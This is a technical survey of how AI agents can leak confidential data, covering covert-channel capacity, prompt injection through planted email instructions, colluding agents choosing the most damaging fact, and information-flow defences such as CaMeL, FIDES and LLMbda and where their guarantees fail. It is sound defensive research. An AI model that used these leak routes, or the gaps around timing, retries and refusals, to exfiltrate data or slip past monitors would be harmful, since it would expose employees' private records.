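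Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, argue for a finer limit, in which n questions reveal at most n times as much as the single most revealing question. However, their proof measures how much a question reveals to an attacker who has not yet learned anything, and an attacker who uses earlier answers can exceed the limit. Suppose a payroll system gives an employee's 100-bit record to anyone who quotes its reference number, which is equally likely to be any of 1,024 numbers, and also gives out the reference number on request. At the start, the most revealing question is the request for the number, which reveals 10 bits, because a guessed number nearly always fails. The limit for two questions is therefore 20 bits, but an attacker who requests the number and then quotes it gets 110. The finer limit holds only if the maximum covers everything the attacker might have learned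 before each question, a condition that counting outcomes does not require.

The count has to include everything the agent can tell apart, such as error messages, refusals, silence and the time at which a reply arrives. If a reply is yes or no and the agent can distinguish eight arrival times, k is 16, and each reply can reveal 4 bits instead of 1. If only the wording counted, the acknowledgement in Moskowitz and Kang's payroll database would have a k of 1 and a limit of zero bits. Anantharam and Verdú (1994), in a conference paper also called *Bits through queues*, showed that a queue that passes on a fixed number of one-bit packets per second can carry more bits than packets, because the gaps between packets also carry information.

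A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, or 13.3 bits, so learning it with certainty takes at least 14 yes-or-no replies. A login screen that only accepts or rejects guesses reveals it far more slowly, because each wrong guess rules out only one code. Finding the right one takes about 5,000 guesses on average. But if the software checks the digits in order and stops at the first wrong one, its refusals may take four slightly different lengths of time. Together with acceptance, these raise k from 2 to 5 and lower the minimum from 14 replies to 6. The timing differences also let a guesser find the digits one at a time, in no more than 40 guesses.

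Suppose a salary is equally likely to be any of 1,024 amounts, £100 apart. Identifying it takes 10 bits, so ten yes-or-no replies about whether it exceeds a given figure are enough. The payroll agent, however, asks for totals. A total in steps of £100 up to about £6.5 million has 65,536 possible values, so one reply can carry up to 16 bits. That limit is too high to stop the agent from working out a salary by subtracting one total from another. If the company let the agent ask only four questions about an employee and answered each with one of four bands, the limit would be 8 bits, which could still narrow the salary to a range of about £400.

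Leaking a 256-bit key takes at least 256 yes-or-no replies, but only one reply of 32 bytes. The key is protected because a payment service has no reason to answer questions about it. A partial leak of the key also does less harm than a partial leak of the salary. Someone who learned 100 bits of the key would still face 2¹⁵⁶ possibilities, too many to try, but learning 8 of the salary's 10 bits would give them most of what they wanted.

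### Keeping an account of the bits

Because the limit grows with the number of replies, a system that relies on it must keep a running total. *Answer-Only Disclosure*, by Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), describes one that does. A small model on the user's device reads a private document, and a larger model in the cloud helps write the answer without seeing the document. For each word or part of a word, a ledger on the device records how far the document shifted the choice from what it would have been without the document, and subtracts that amount from the answer's budget. When the budget runs out, the document stops influencing the text. Each answer has its own budget, so n answers about one document can reveal n times the budget of a single answer.

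Their audit of an older system shows why a count of leaked information must include everything that reaches the receiver. In that system, the small model drafts a few words at a time and the cloud model accepts or rejects them. A secret six-digit code never appeared in an answer, but in 5 of 48 sessions all six digits reached the cloud in rejected drafts. In the new system, every message to the cloud contains only text from the answer, but the guarantee doesn't cover the timing of messages.

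Yuan and colleagues needed large budgets to get useful answers. On mathematics problems whose numbers were hidden from the cloud, answers written without a budget used an average of 52 to 72 nats. With budgets of 16 nats or less, accuracy stayed close to that of the cloud model alone. A six-digit code is only 13.8 nats, so a budget large enough to help with these problems would also be large enough to leak an entire short secret. In the audit, budgets of 4 and 16 nats kept the code out of the answers, but the 16-nat guarantee was too weak to rule out a leak of the whole code.

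A limit on mutual information is also weaker than a limit on the number of outcomes, even when both equal the same number of bits. Mutual information is an average, and a system that reveals a six-digit code in full 29% of the time and otherwise reveals nothing averages about 4 nats. Yuan and colleagues therefore prove only that a 4-nat budget keeps the chance of guessing the code to 0.34 or less. By contrast, n replies with k possible outcomes each can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most kⁿ. A channel with 54 possible outcomes in total, also about 4 nats, thus limits that chance to 54 in a million.

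*L3M* includes a design, not yet implemented, for a similar account in bytes. It records how much of each kind of information has entered an agent and how much the agent has sent since, and takes the smaller total as the most that can have leaked. An agent that has read 64 bytes of secret data and then sends two 50-byte requests can have leaked at most 64 bytes. The design also reduces how much the private agent can send by having a public agent offer a menu of N options, from which the private agent picks one. The choice carries at most log₂ N bits, or one byte for a menu of 256, however much the private agent has read. This works only if the receiving agent understands the options without help from the private side, because any secret data used to write the options would count in full toward the leak.

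### The Orange Book's thresholds

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, in the US Defense Department's Orange Book, is the best-known attempt to say how much leakage is tolerable. It classes a channel of more than 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and a computer that leaks data as fast as an ordinary device prints it can hardly be called secure. It considers channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, because every shared system has some slow channels built deep into its design, and slowing them further would reduce performance too much for legitimate users. It also recommends that systems be able, where possible, to record the use of any channel that can exceed one bit in ten seconds, so that administrators can detect a serious leak and deal with it.

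In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), the National Computer Security Center conceded that the numbers in the 1985 edition were "not justified based on any specific policy". It argued that nobody can set a sensible limit without knowing what the system is for, and gave two examples. In the first, a system holds 10,000 satellite images of crops, and a channel leaks 10,000 bits per second. Each image takes about 200 seconds to leak, so 18 images leak in an hour. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the collection, and an audit would probably catch the leak in that time. The Center considered this negligible, but noted that information about the source of the images might need stronger protection.

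The second example is a system that generates 64-bit encryption keys, each valid for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, slow enough to be exempt from the recommended audit, leaks a key in under 11 minutes. The guide suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that a key would expire before all of it leaked.

The same arithmetic gives these times for other secrets, assuming the sender has the secret and uses the channel at full rate without errors. The last column is for 1,000 salaries of 10 bits each.

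| Rate in bits per second | Yes-or-no diagnosis | Four-digit code | 256-bit key | 1,000 salaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 seconds | 0.13 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 1 min 40 s |
| 1 | 1 second | 13 seconds | 4 min 16 s | 2 h 47 min |
| 0.1 | 10 seconds | 2 min 13 s | 42 min 40 s | 28 hours |
| 0.002 | 8 min 20 s | 1 h 51 min | 36 hours | 58 days |

At the rate the Orange Book usually accepts, a key leaks in about four minutes. A payment key that stays valid for 90 days would need a limit of about 0.00003 bits per second, which is lower than even the guide's stricter limit. Replacing the key every day would help more than slowing the channel a little further. A diagnosis can't be replaced, and no rate in the table protects it for even ten minutes.

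According to the guide, a sender may also be able to run several channels at once, which raises the total rate. A company with many agents would have to add up the rates of their channels, except where the agents share a bottleneck such as the single queue that Sundaresan and Verdú analysed.

### A channel with zero capacity that delivers a message

Moskowitz and Kang showed that even a capacity of zero does not make a short secret safe. Their channel has two symbols and no noise, but it gets slower with use. The first symbol takes 1 tick, the second 2, the third 4 and the fourth 8, and the time goes on doubling. Sending n bits takes

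1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 ticks.

Capacity is the long-run rate, and n/(2ⁿ − 1) approaches zero as n grows, so the capacity is zero. The channel still delivers 4 bits in 15 ticks without error.

If a tick is a second, a salary of 10 bits gets through in 17 minutes, and a four-digit code, which needs 14 symbols, in about four and a half hours. Twenty bits take 12 days, and a 256-bit key would never arrive. Zero capacity therefore protects the key but not a diagnosis, which gets through in one second. Moskowitz and Kang give a second, more extreme example, in which a channel with zero capacity delivers 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise after that.

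They proposed that designers use a small message criterion alongside capacity. It specifies what leakage a system will tolerate by means of three numbers:

1. the length of the message, in bits
2. the time it takes to get through
3. its fidelity, the percentage of accuracy with which it arrives.

A designer may tolerate the leak of a 10-bit message if it takes a week or arrives too garbled to use. The criterion can also become stricter as the data become more sensitive. Moskowitz and Kang gave its form but no values, so a designer still has to choose them.

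For the payroll agent, the criterion is more useful than a rate. A company could decide that an outsider must never learn a yes-or-no diagnosis with 90 per cent accuracy during an employee's career. The message is then only one bit long and the period is a whole career, so protection depends entirely on limiting fidelity. This is hard to achieve, because even the flip machine, with a capacity of only 0.53 bits per trial, would give the right diagnosis nine times in ten.

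### Spending one bit on the most damaging fact

Schroeder de Witt argues that even a small leak through a channel that a company cannot close can do more than a small amount of harm if the sender can choose what to leak. In his version of Lampson's bill example, the customer can check only whether the bill is roughly plausible. She cannot use masking because she cannot work out the right sum herself. She can only put an upper limit on the leak, which is the capacity of the channel times the number of messages.

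An ordinary faulty program would waste most of that capacity, because one arbitrary bit from a payroll table is usually useless to anyone. But if the service and its owner can both reason and share much common knowledge about the world, each can work out which fact in the data would do the most damage and expect the other to reach the same conclusion. They can then settle on the subject of the message without communicating, just as two people who have lost each other in a city may both go to the main station. The channel then has to carry only the answer, which for a diagnosis is one bit.

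Schroeder de Witt does not dispute the limit on bits, which is a fact about the channel and holds for any sender. His objection is to the step from a limit on bits to a limit on harm. He holds that the step is sound if at least one of three things is true:

1. The sender is not strategic.
2. The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact.
3. The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact they could settle on.

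Ordinary capacity limits often meet the last condition when the harm comes from leaking a large amount of data, but the condition is very hard to meet when leaking a single fact, such as a diagnosis, would do the harm. If one employee in a hundred has the diagnosis, its entropy is only 0.08 bits, so a single clean yes-or-no reply, which can carry one bit, is far too much. Even a capacity below the entropy may not be enough. If half of a group has the diagnosis, its entropy is one bit, and the flip machine, at 0.53 bits, would meet the condition and still usually reveal the diagnosis. Schroeder de Witt recognises elsewhere in the note that limiting the harm would require a channel that carries almost no information about the fact, which amounts to removing the channel.

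The condition about shared knowledge offers little protection either, because an attacker can plant an instruction that names the fact they want. Neither party then has to guess what the other has in mind. Some early experimental evidence suggests that language models can settle on shared conventions and hide simple messages, but an attacker who can write to the agent does not need it to have these abilities.

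Schroeder de Witt accepts that the mechanism is compression, with the parties' shared knowledge working like a codebook agreed in advance, a standard idea in information theory. He replies that compression in general does not favor any particular information, while a strategic sender keeps whatever will do the most harm. He also acknowledges that researchers in quantitative information flow, who measure leaks, have long weighted them by their value to an attacker and have studied attackers who adapt. He adds that the communicating agents choose the damaging fact themselves, whereas in the earlier models the value of each leak is fixed in advance. The reply is fair, but the contribution is modest because it corrects how people interpret capacity limits without changing the mathematics.

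Unlike the payroll agent, his sender has the confidential data from the start. Being strategic cannot help an agent leak a secret if all its inputs are independent of that secret, and the payroll agent's inputs are nearly independent of the payment key.

The agent can ask questions about salaries and diagnoses, so the same argument applies to its questions. If it can choose them freely, it can use its first reply to get the most damaging fact, just as Schroeder de Witt's sender uses its first bit to send it. If the payroll system will answer whether a named employee is on medical leave, a limit of one reply does not protect that employee. But the designer has a control that Lampson's customer lacked, because the company decides which questions the system answers. An agent that may ask only for totals over large, fixed groups cannot single out one person, however clever it is. Limits on the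 kind of question therefore protect a short secret better than limits on the number of bits.

Neither kind of limit covers a trusted component that releases the data itself. If the agent can choose whether the monthly payroll report goes to the accountant's address or a thief's, it needs only one bit to make the component send the thief the whole payroll table.

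## Guarantees proved for agent programs that hide data from the model

An agent can send a payroll report that its model has never read. The model that plans the work uses only a name for the report, and ordinary software fetches the contents when it carries out the step. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a design of this kind as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. One model, the planner, takes the user's request and can call tools. A second, quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text but has no tools. A conventional program, the controller, passes values between them. If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the work goes like this:

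1. The planner asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name $VAR1.
2. The planner asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and tells the planner only that the step is finished.
4. The planner writes a reply containing the name $VAR2, and the controller fills in the summary when it shows the reply to the user.

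Willison allowed one exception, in which the quarantined model may pick from a fixed set of categories and the controller may pass on the answer after checking that it is in the set. He called the whole solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build, a single mistake can let untrusted text reach the planner, and an attacker could still trick the user into copying private data out by hand.

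Willison wanted to keep attackers' text away from the planner, but the same arrangement also keeps out private data. If the planner writes its whole plan before any tool runs, the plan cannot depend on the salaries. But the plan can include a step such as "if the March total is over budget, email the director". The controller tests that condition on the hidden data, and anyone who can see the director's inbox learns the result. A proof of secrecy therefore has to cover both the model that writes the plan and the program that carries it out.

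### What CaMeL and FIDES track

Suppose the user asks the payroll agent to send the March report to the address in the accountant's latest email. The planner writes a correct plan, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and an instruction planted in the email can make it return a thief's address. The report then goes to the thief, even though the planner never read the planted instruction. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, acknowledged this flaw in his pattern and described how CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, deals with it.

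CaMeL's planner writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. For example, it treats an address taken from an email as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as a Python function that runs at that moment. A policy for email might allow known recipients and ask the user about anyone else. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain these policies, and that users who get too many approval requests may start to approve everything.

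CaMeL's developers also examined leaks that don't copy any data. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), their analysis covers outside requests that a program makes only under some condition, errors that change what the program does next, and a timing example that needs a clock. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tracks the data a condition depends on, and its interpreter provides no clock. The developers left a formal proof for later work.

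FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), comes with a proof of a limited property. It gives every value a two-part label that records whether the value is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines values, the result's label combines their restrictions. For example, if payroll and finance staff may read the pay table, and payroll and personnel staff may read the leave records, only payroll staff may read anything computed from both.

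FIDES's planner chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. If a result has a stricter label than the planner's context, the system stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can read the variable, but its context then takes on the stricter label, which can block later tool calls. It can also ask a quarantined model a question about the variable and restrict the answer to a type, such as yes or no. The answer's label records the type, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer, which carries at most one bit, from an untrusted email and still reject free text from the same email.

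Most of these guarantees rest on two policies. The first allows a consequential action only if everything that led to it is trusted. The second lets the agent send data only to people who are allowed to read it. Costa and colleagues note that the first policy alone is a form of robust declassification, because only trusted data can then trigger a release.

The property proved is explicit secrecy. Take one run of the agent and let g be the combined effect of its steps on the stored data. For any two sets of stored data d₁ and d₂ that differ only in their secrets, g(d₁) and g(d₂) must agree on everything public. The definition holds the steps fixed while changing the secrets, so it does not cover whether different secrets would have led the agent to take different steps. It also leaves out timing and the length of network packets. The proof assumes that the model always gives the same response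 to the same input.

The email to the director satisfies explicit secrecy as long as its wording is fixed, even though its arrival reveals that the total is over budget. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker property over full noninterference, under which nothing an observer sees may depend on a secret. In their view, enforcing noninterference would amount to forbidding any tool call that might write public data after any call that might read secret data. That would stop most useful work. But because FIDES is proved to satisfy only the weaker property, the proof does not cover what someone can learn from the agent's choices.

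### The branch not taken

An implicit flow is a leak in which a secret affects what an observer sees by deciding which steps a program takes. A monitor can catch the simple cases by treating everything the program does inside a condition that depends on a secret as secret, but it tracks only the steps that run.

Suppose a variable starts out public with the value "not on leave", and the program changes it only if a hidden record shows that the employee is on leave. The monitor marks the variable secret when the program changes it. If the employee is not on leave, the monitor sees no change, so the variable stays public. Its value then reveals what the hidden record says about the employee, and a tool that accepts only public data will accept it.

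Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands found it in CaMeL, whose interpreter raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, accepts the criticism, says its own system inherits the fault, and calls a repair important future work. In that system, untrusted data can also affect which branch of its plan the program takes, and so change what outsiders see.

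An agent can leak information by leaving something unchanged, even without program variables. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) asked agents to tidy a document that mixed real and invented personal records. The agents wrote nothing sensitive, but the entries they left alone showed which records were real.

One remedy is to examine both branches before the program runs, but an agent's model may still be writing code during the run. The other is to stop the program whenever it tries to change something public inside a condition that depends on a secret. In the leave example, the program stops if the employee is on leave and continues if not, so whether it stops reveals the secret even though the variable no longer does.

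### One bit per run

Whether a run finishes is a yes-or-no outcome, so it can reveal at most one bit. Most proofs about information flow allow this leak, because ruling it out would require proving that secrets can never affect whether a program finishes. The leak is small only if there are few runs. If each run can test a different question, the bits add up, and ten runs could identify a salary among 1,024 possible values.

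Agents routinely retry failed work. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that starts another attempt after an error, and CaMeL does not track labels in that loop. As Garby and colleagues point out, each attempt begins with clean labels even though it depends on how the last one failed. CaMeL censors the error messages to limit the damage, but no theorem bounds how much still leaks. A company that accepted a leak of one bit per run might therefore leak the whole secret over repeated attempts.

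*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also counts one leaked bit per execution for an error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition. It recommends that tools return success and failure in the same structured form, and that the program handle both with the same steps and in the same time. This would prevent leaks through errors the designers anticipated, but a policy check must still stop forbidden actions, and stopping one can reveal information.

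### Labels on every value

LLMbda, built by Garby and colleagues, is a small programming language for writing agents. It adds a few operations to the lambda calculus, a minimal language made of functions. A program can send a prompt to a model and receive a response, which may itself be code to run. It can also fork the conversation into a temporary copy, or clear the conversation to start from nothing. To quarantine untrusted text, a program forks the conversation, clears the copy and puts the text there. A programmer can therefore write the dual-model pattern in a few lines, whereas CaMeL and FIDES build it into the system.

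Every value has a label. In the simplest version, the label may contain U for untrusted, S for secret, both or neither, and a value computed from others gets all their letters. The conversation also has a label. If a program sends a secret to the model, the whole conversation becomes secret, as does every later response, including any code the model writes. The interpreter also keeps a label for the current point in the program, which becomes secret inside a branch whose condition depends on a secret. While that label is secret, the program may not add to a public conversation.

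The main theorem is called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. Choose an observer and consider two starting points that look the same to that observer, with the same public data but different secrets. Let D₀(q) and D₁(q) be the probabilities that the observer ends up with output q in each case. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish. The theorem states that there is always a third set of numbers W with

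D₀(q) ≤ W(q) and D₁(q) ≤ W(q) for every q, and Σ W(q) ≤ 1.

Letting more of the runs finish could make the two cases identical. Suppose that with one salary the agent answers "done" 60% of the time and "queued" 40% of the time. With another salary it answers "done" 50% of the time and "queued" 40%, and stops without an answer in the other 10% of runs. The theorem allows this because W can be 60% for "done" and 40% for "queued". If the second salary instead gave "done" 40% of the time and "queued" 60%, W would have to be at least 60% for each answer. That adds up to at least 120%, so no LLMbda program can behave this way.

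Garby and colleagues first tried a definition that compared only the runs that finish, but found it was wrong. In the permitted example, the comparison would be between 60% and 56%, which would count as a leak in the answers even though the only difference is that some runs stopped.

They also prove a limit on the difference between the answers:

½ Σ |D₀(q) − D₁(q)| ≤ (s₀ + s₁)/2,

where s₀ and s₁ are the probabilities that a run never finishes. Both sides equal 5% in the example. If every run finishes, the right-hand side is zero and the answers have exactly the same probabilities whatever the secret is. At the other extreme, a program that always finishes with one salary and never with another satisfies the theorem, yet it reveals which salary it has to anyone who can tell that it has stopped.

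The proof uses an imaginary second interpreter that skips any computation once the computation's label becomes too secret for the observer, and substitutes an empty value. Since this interpreter never reads the secrets, it gives the same probabilities W from both starting points. Skipping can only make a program finish more often, so W is at least as large as both D₀ and D₁.

The guarantee covers every program in the language, including programs whose code a compromised model writes during the run. The whole proof has been checked in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. The interpreter that calls the model when an agent runs is also a Lean program. A further theorem shows that the interpreter's results have the probabilities the mathematics describes, provided that the model's responses follow fixed probabilities given the conversation. This makes the guarantee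 much stronger than a proof about a simplified design that engineers then reimplement by hand.

### Releasing data on purpose

LLMbda has an explicit construct, `endorse`, that relabels an untrusted value as trusted. In one example, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few fixed categories, and the program endorses the category and uses it as the subject of a reply. The sender can then affect the subject only by changing which category the model picks. The same reasoning applies to FIDES's yes-or-no answers, but in LLMbda each exception is a line of code that a reviewer can find.

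Endorsing a value removes only the U (untrusted) from its label, so a secret value stays secret. Garby and colleagues prove that the secrecy guarantee holds after any number of endorsements, whatever untrusted inputs an attacker chooses. Removing the S (secret) instead would be declassification, which would keep the trust guarantee but lose the secrecy guarantee.

The theorem concerns labels, while the tools determine where data with a given label may go. Suppose the payroll agent's email tool may send secret reports to any trusted address. If the agent endorses an address that a thief planted, the tool sends the thief the report even though no label is wrong. A tool that checks whether the particular recipient may read the report would block the email.

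### What the banking tests measured

AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives agents office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and plants instructions in the data they read. Garby and colleagues tested Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, on the banking tasks. Randori first practises on artificial data until its code works, and only then runs the code on the simulated bank account. They ran each combination of 16 tasks and 9 attacks three times with each of three models, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs.

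Randori resisted all but two attacks. Both failures came from the same task, in which the user tells the agent to make whatever payment a file specifies and the attacker has replaced the file's contents. The agent had endorsed the file, as the task required. Without the ability to endorse, the agent resisted the attack but completed fewer ordinary tasks.

The table gives the number of ordinary tasks completed without any attack, out of 48 attempts, for the two models on which Garby and colleagues ran both systems.

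| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 | 31 |
| Randori without endorsement | not tested | 26 |
| CaMeL with policy checks off | 32 | 34 |
| CaMeL with policy checks on | 18 | 18 |

With its checks on, Randori did about as well as CaMeL without checks and nearly twice as well as CaMeL with them. This shows that strict tracking can be practical, but the comparison used only 16 different tasks, and the margins of error, around 20 percentage points or more, are too large to tell which system is more useful.

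The attack results are weaker evidence about labels than the headline figure suggests. With its policy checks off, CaMeL resisted 617 of the 622 attacked runs that finished. For 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that a plan for the user's task would not normally contain, so writing the plan before reading untrusted data nearly always defeated these attacks. The two exceptions came from a task in which the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a file. CaMeL's planner had written a program with a step ready for each tool, so the attacker's text could determine which steps ran.

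The tests provide even less evidence about secrecy. AgentDojo scores whether the attacker's task, such as sending money to the wrong account, was completed. If the attack fails, that doesn't show that the agent's payments and messages would have been the same with a different account balance. In their own AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues found that FIDES stopped every attack when its policies were on, but in those tests it hid data from the planner only if the data were untrusted, never because they were confidential. The evidence for secrecy comes from the theorems, while the AgentDojo results mainly show that agents can resist planted instructions and still get work done.

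### Summaries and recoverable checks

Several designs from 2026 provide a weaker guarantee in order to keep the ordinary agent loop. In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), a trusted gateway stores each protected value and gives the agent a random reference to it. A separate program, the executor, replaces the reference with the value only after checking that a policy has approved that exact request.

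If the agent gets nothing but references and harmless details, Ma and Schmid prove that it learns almost nothing about the values. Its advantage in telling two secrets apart comes from guessing a reference it was never given, which succeeds with a probability of at most

qN / 2^κ,

for q guesses, N references in use and references of κ bits, plus a small term if software generates the references from a key. With 128 bits, a million guesses and a million references, that is about 3 in 10²⁷. The proof treats the policy's decisions as information the agent may have, so it does not limit what refusals reveal.

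The system Ma and Schmid tested is less strict, because an agent that sees only references often can't plan. The gateway adds a short summary, which keeps up to eight items from a list and the first 512 characters of a text, and replaces email addresses and account numbers with stand-ins. According to a second theorem, the agent can learn no more than the sum of the differences between the summaries that different secrets would produce. Ma and Schmid measured those differences on 122 pairs of inputs that differed in one sensitive place, and the summaries differed for 35 pairs.

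The average difference, 0.287, depends on which pairs were chosen and is not a limit for any particular secret. A change of bank account number never showed, while a change in a subject line or in the opening of a message always did. The example invoice summary includes the amount, and a payroll summary that included the salary would reveal it.

The AgentLeak benchmark checks for private data in an agent's answers, its messages to other agents and its shared memory. SecureClaw leaked data in 16 of 496 attacked scenarios (about 3%), compared with 94% for an agent with no defence. Fifteen of the 16 leaks were in the final answer. In a smaller test of 24 attacked scenarios, removing the references brought back leaks between agents in five, while removing the executor's checks brought back none. This is good evidence that keeping raw values away from the model stops it from passing them around.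 These tests don't measure what someone could infer from the agent's choices.

If labels can only get stricter, an agent that has read one confidential file may be unable to send anything for the rest of the task. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) try to let the agent keep working. Before each tool call, their system works out what the agent's label would be afterwards and checks the call against that label. Checking against the earlier label would let through a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step. When the result comes back, the system checks it again before the model can read it.

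If a check fails, APPA searches for another permitted way to proceed, such as completing a required earlier step, getting approval for that one call or passing the data through a registered redaction tool. The agent can also read a file in a disposable branch that returns only a value from a fixed set, while the main context keeps its old label. If the main model reads that value, the value can affect the model's later choices.

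Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a release that fails its checks cannot happen without a recorded approval from someone entitled to give it. They state that this is "not general noninterference". In 1,320 test episodes with the system on, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed between 64% and 91% of their tasks. A company that mainly wants to know who authorised each release may find this guarantee more useful than LLMbda's theorem, but the guarantee does not limit what the permitted releases reveal together.

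*Agent libOS* takes a similar approach to approvals. It also keeps labels on messages between its processes, so an agent can't remove a label by passing the data to a helper. Shim and colleagues' proposed system checks every attempt to write or share, but it uses a separate model call to judge whether the text discloses a protected record. It reduced leakage to between 0 and 3.3% in their tests, but there is no proof for the part that depends on the model's judgement.

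### Outside the theorems

None of these proofs rules out leaks through timing. Costa and colleagues and Kravchenko and colleagues exclude timing explicitly, and LLMbda's mathematics describes what a program outputs and how often, but not when. A payroll agent that takes longer to process large salaries could satisfy every theorem in this section. Termination can also leak more in practice than in theory. In theory, nobody can be sure that a silent program will never answer, but a real company sets a time limit and records a failure. LLMbda includes the retry loop in the program it tracks, but if an outside scheduler restarts the agent after each failure, the leaked bits add up again.

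The proofs take the labels as given, so if a developer marks leave dates as public, the agent may send them to anyone without breaking any rule. Ma and Schmid found that leakage rose when they deliberately left some protected fields unmarked, while marking too many did little harm, which is a reason to err on the side of marking too many.

Finally, the tracked program depends on outside components. LLMbda's proof assumes that all the data sources are inside the program, but a real payroll database or payment service is not. The model is usually outside too, so when an agent prompts a quarantined model about an employee's medical leave, the interpreter sends that text over the network to the company that runs the model. The theorem treats the model as a source of responses, not as an observer, and FIDES's threat model assumes that no attacker sees the prompts. Willison notes that CaMeL's quarantined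 model can be small enough to run on the user's own machine, so that the planner's provider sees the request but not the private data.

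## Experiments on learning a hidden fact from refusals and permitted data

LLMbda, FIDES and similar systems label data by where it came from. If an agent works out an employee's salary entirely from public data, its conclusion also counts as public, so the agent can send it to anyone without breaking a rule.

### Refusals

A refusal can itself reveal information. Millen observed in 1987 that computers contain sources of information besides the files they protect, such as "the very error messages that deny access to some objects". *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) applies the point to agents. Suppose a planted instruction makes the payroll agent try to open an employee's disciplinary record, and the error is "permission denied" rather than "no such record". The agent now knows that the record exists, as in Ryan's example of the classified file, and can mention this in its next email.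 Software that tracks data would not flag the email, because none of its text came from the record.

Chinaei's definition of this leak has four conditions:

1. The system denies an action.
2. A later action has an outside effect, such as sending a message.
3. No data returned by a tool connect the two actions.
4. The denial influenced the later action, so the agent would have behaved differently if it had not made the attempt or had not seen the refusal.

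The fourth condition is hard to check because nobody can reliably trace which earlier events a model's choice depended on. Chinaei's monitor, ARM, uses a rule of thumb instead. It keeps a graph of the agent's tool calls, the data they returned and the calls it denied. After each denial, it marks the next call as influenced by that denial and blocks it, whatever the call is.

Chinaei built three scenarios by hand to test ARM, and only the first involves a refusal. In the first, the agent tries to read a protected system file, is refused, and then emails someone to say that the file exists. In the second, the agent passes text from an untrusted email through a formatting tool before sending it on. In the third, a contact record combines a trusted name with an untrusted address, and the agent writes to the address. ARM blocked the final action every time, and a simple tracking baseline never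 did. The baseline looked for a call's values in the agent's history but did not trace where they had come from.

The scenarios show what ARM can represent, but they are weak evidence of how well it would work in use. Chinaei designed each one so that the outcome would depend on a feature missing from the deliberately minimal baseline, and ran no large tests with current models choosing the actions. Chinaei acknowledges that the rule can block a harmless call that follows a denial, and can miss a leak that the agent delays or passes through several steps, but gives no figure for how often either happens. The published pseudocode, read literally, would also treat the blocked call as a new denial, and so block the next call and the one after that. Chinaei does not claim that ARM provides full noninterference, and ARM does not cover timing.

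The first scenario also shows that a refusal can influence an agent without revealing a secret. ARM refused the request before it reached the system that held the file, because the file's path matched a list of sensitive paths. It would have refused in the same way if the file had not existed. The refusal therefore revealed one of ARM's rules but nothing about the file, and the agent's email was a guess. A refusal leaks a secret only if the decision to refuse, or its wording or timing, depends on that secret.

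Database researchers had already built a defence on this distinction. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2013), in *Denials leak information*, consider a database that refuses a question whenever the true answer would reveal someone's value. UT Austin's lecture slides *Query Auditing* credit Nissim with an example that uses a sum and a maximum, adapted here to payroll. The agent knows that three employees earn £150,000 in total, and it asks for the highest salary. If the highest is £60,000, the answer does not reveal what any particular person earns, so the database gives it. If the highest is £50,000, all three must earn exactly that amount, so the database refuses, and its refusal reveals all three salaries.

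The remedy is simulatable auditing, in which the database decides whether to answer using only the new question and earlier questions and answers, never the true answer to the new question. The questioner could work out the decision alone, so they learn nothing from a refusal. This leads to more refusals. In the example, the database can never answer the question about the highest salary, because one of the possible answers would reveal everything.

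Uninformative refusals also make an agent less efficient. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested five models with bare refusals and with refusals that explained what was missing. With explanations, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the agents met the requirement and went ahead after 9.1% of denied actions instead of 5.5%. Overall task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance. An explanation such as "get the user's confirmation first" depends on the company's rules and what the agent has done so far, not on anyone's salary. A company could therefore keep such explanations and drop the ones that depend on the hidden data.

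### Permitted totals

Subtracting one payroll total from another can reveal a salary, and the obvious safeguard is to refuse totals for very small groups. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed that this hardly helps. Their example is a table of twelve people at a university, in a database that answers questions only about groups of two to ten. The questioner knows that Dodd is a woman and a professor of computer science, and wants to know her salary. These are the five women in the table:

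| Employee | Department | Position | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |
| Dodd | Computer science | Professor | $15,000 |
| Flynn | Statistics | Professor | $22,000 |
| Irons | Computer science | Student | $3,000 |
| Knapp | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |

The questioner first asks for the total pay of all the women, which is $90,000, and then for the total pay of the women who are not professors of computer science, which is $75,000. The groups have five and four members, so the database answers both. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. Asking for the size of each group confirms that the second group leaves out exactly one person.

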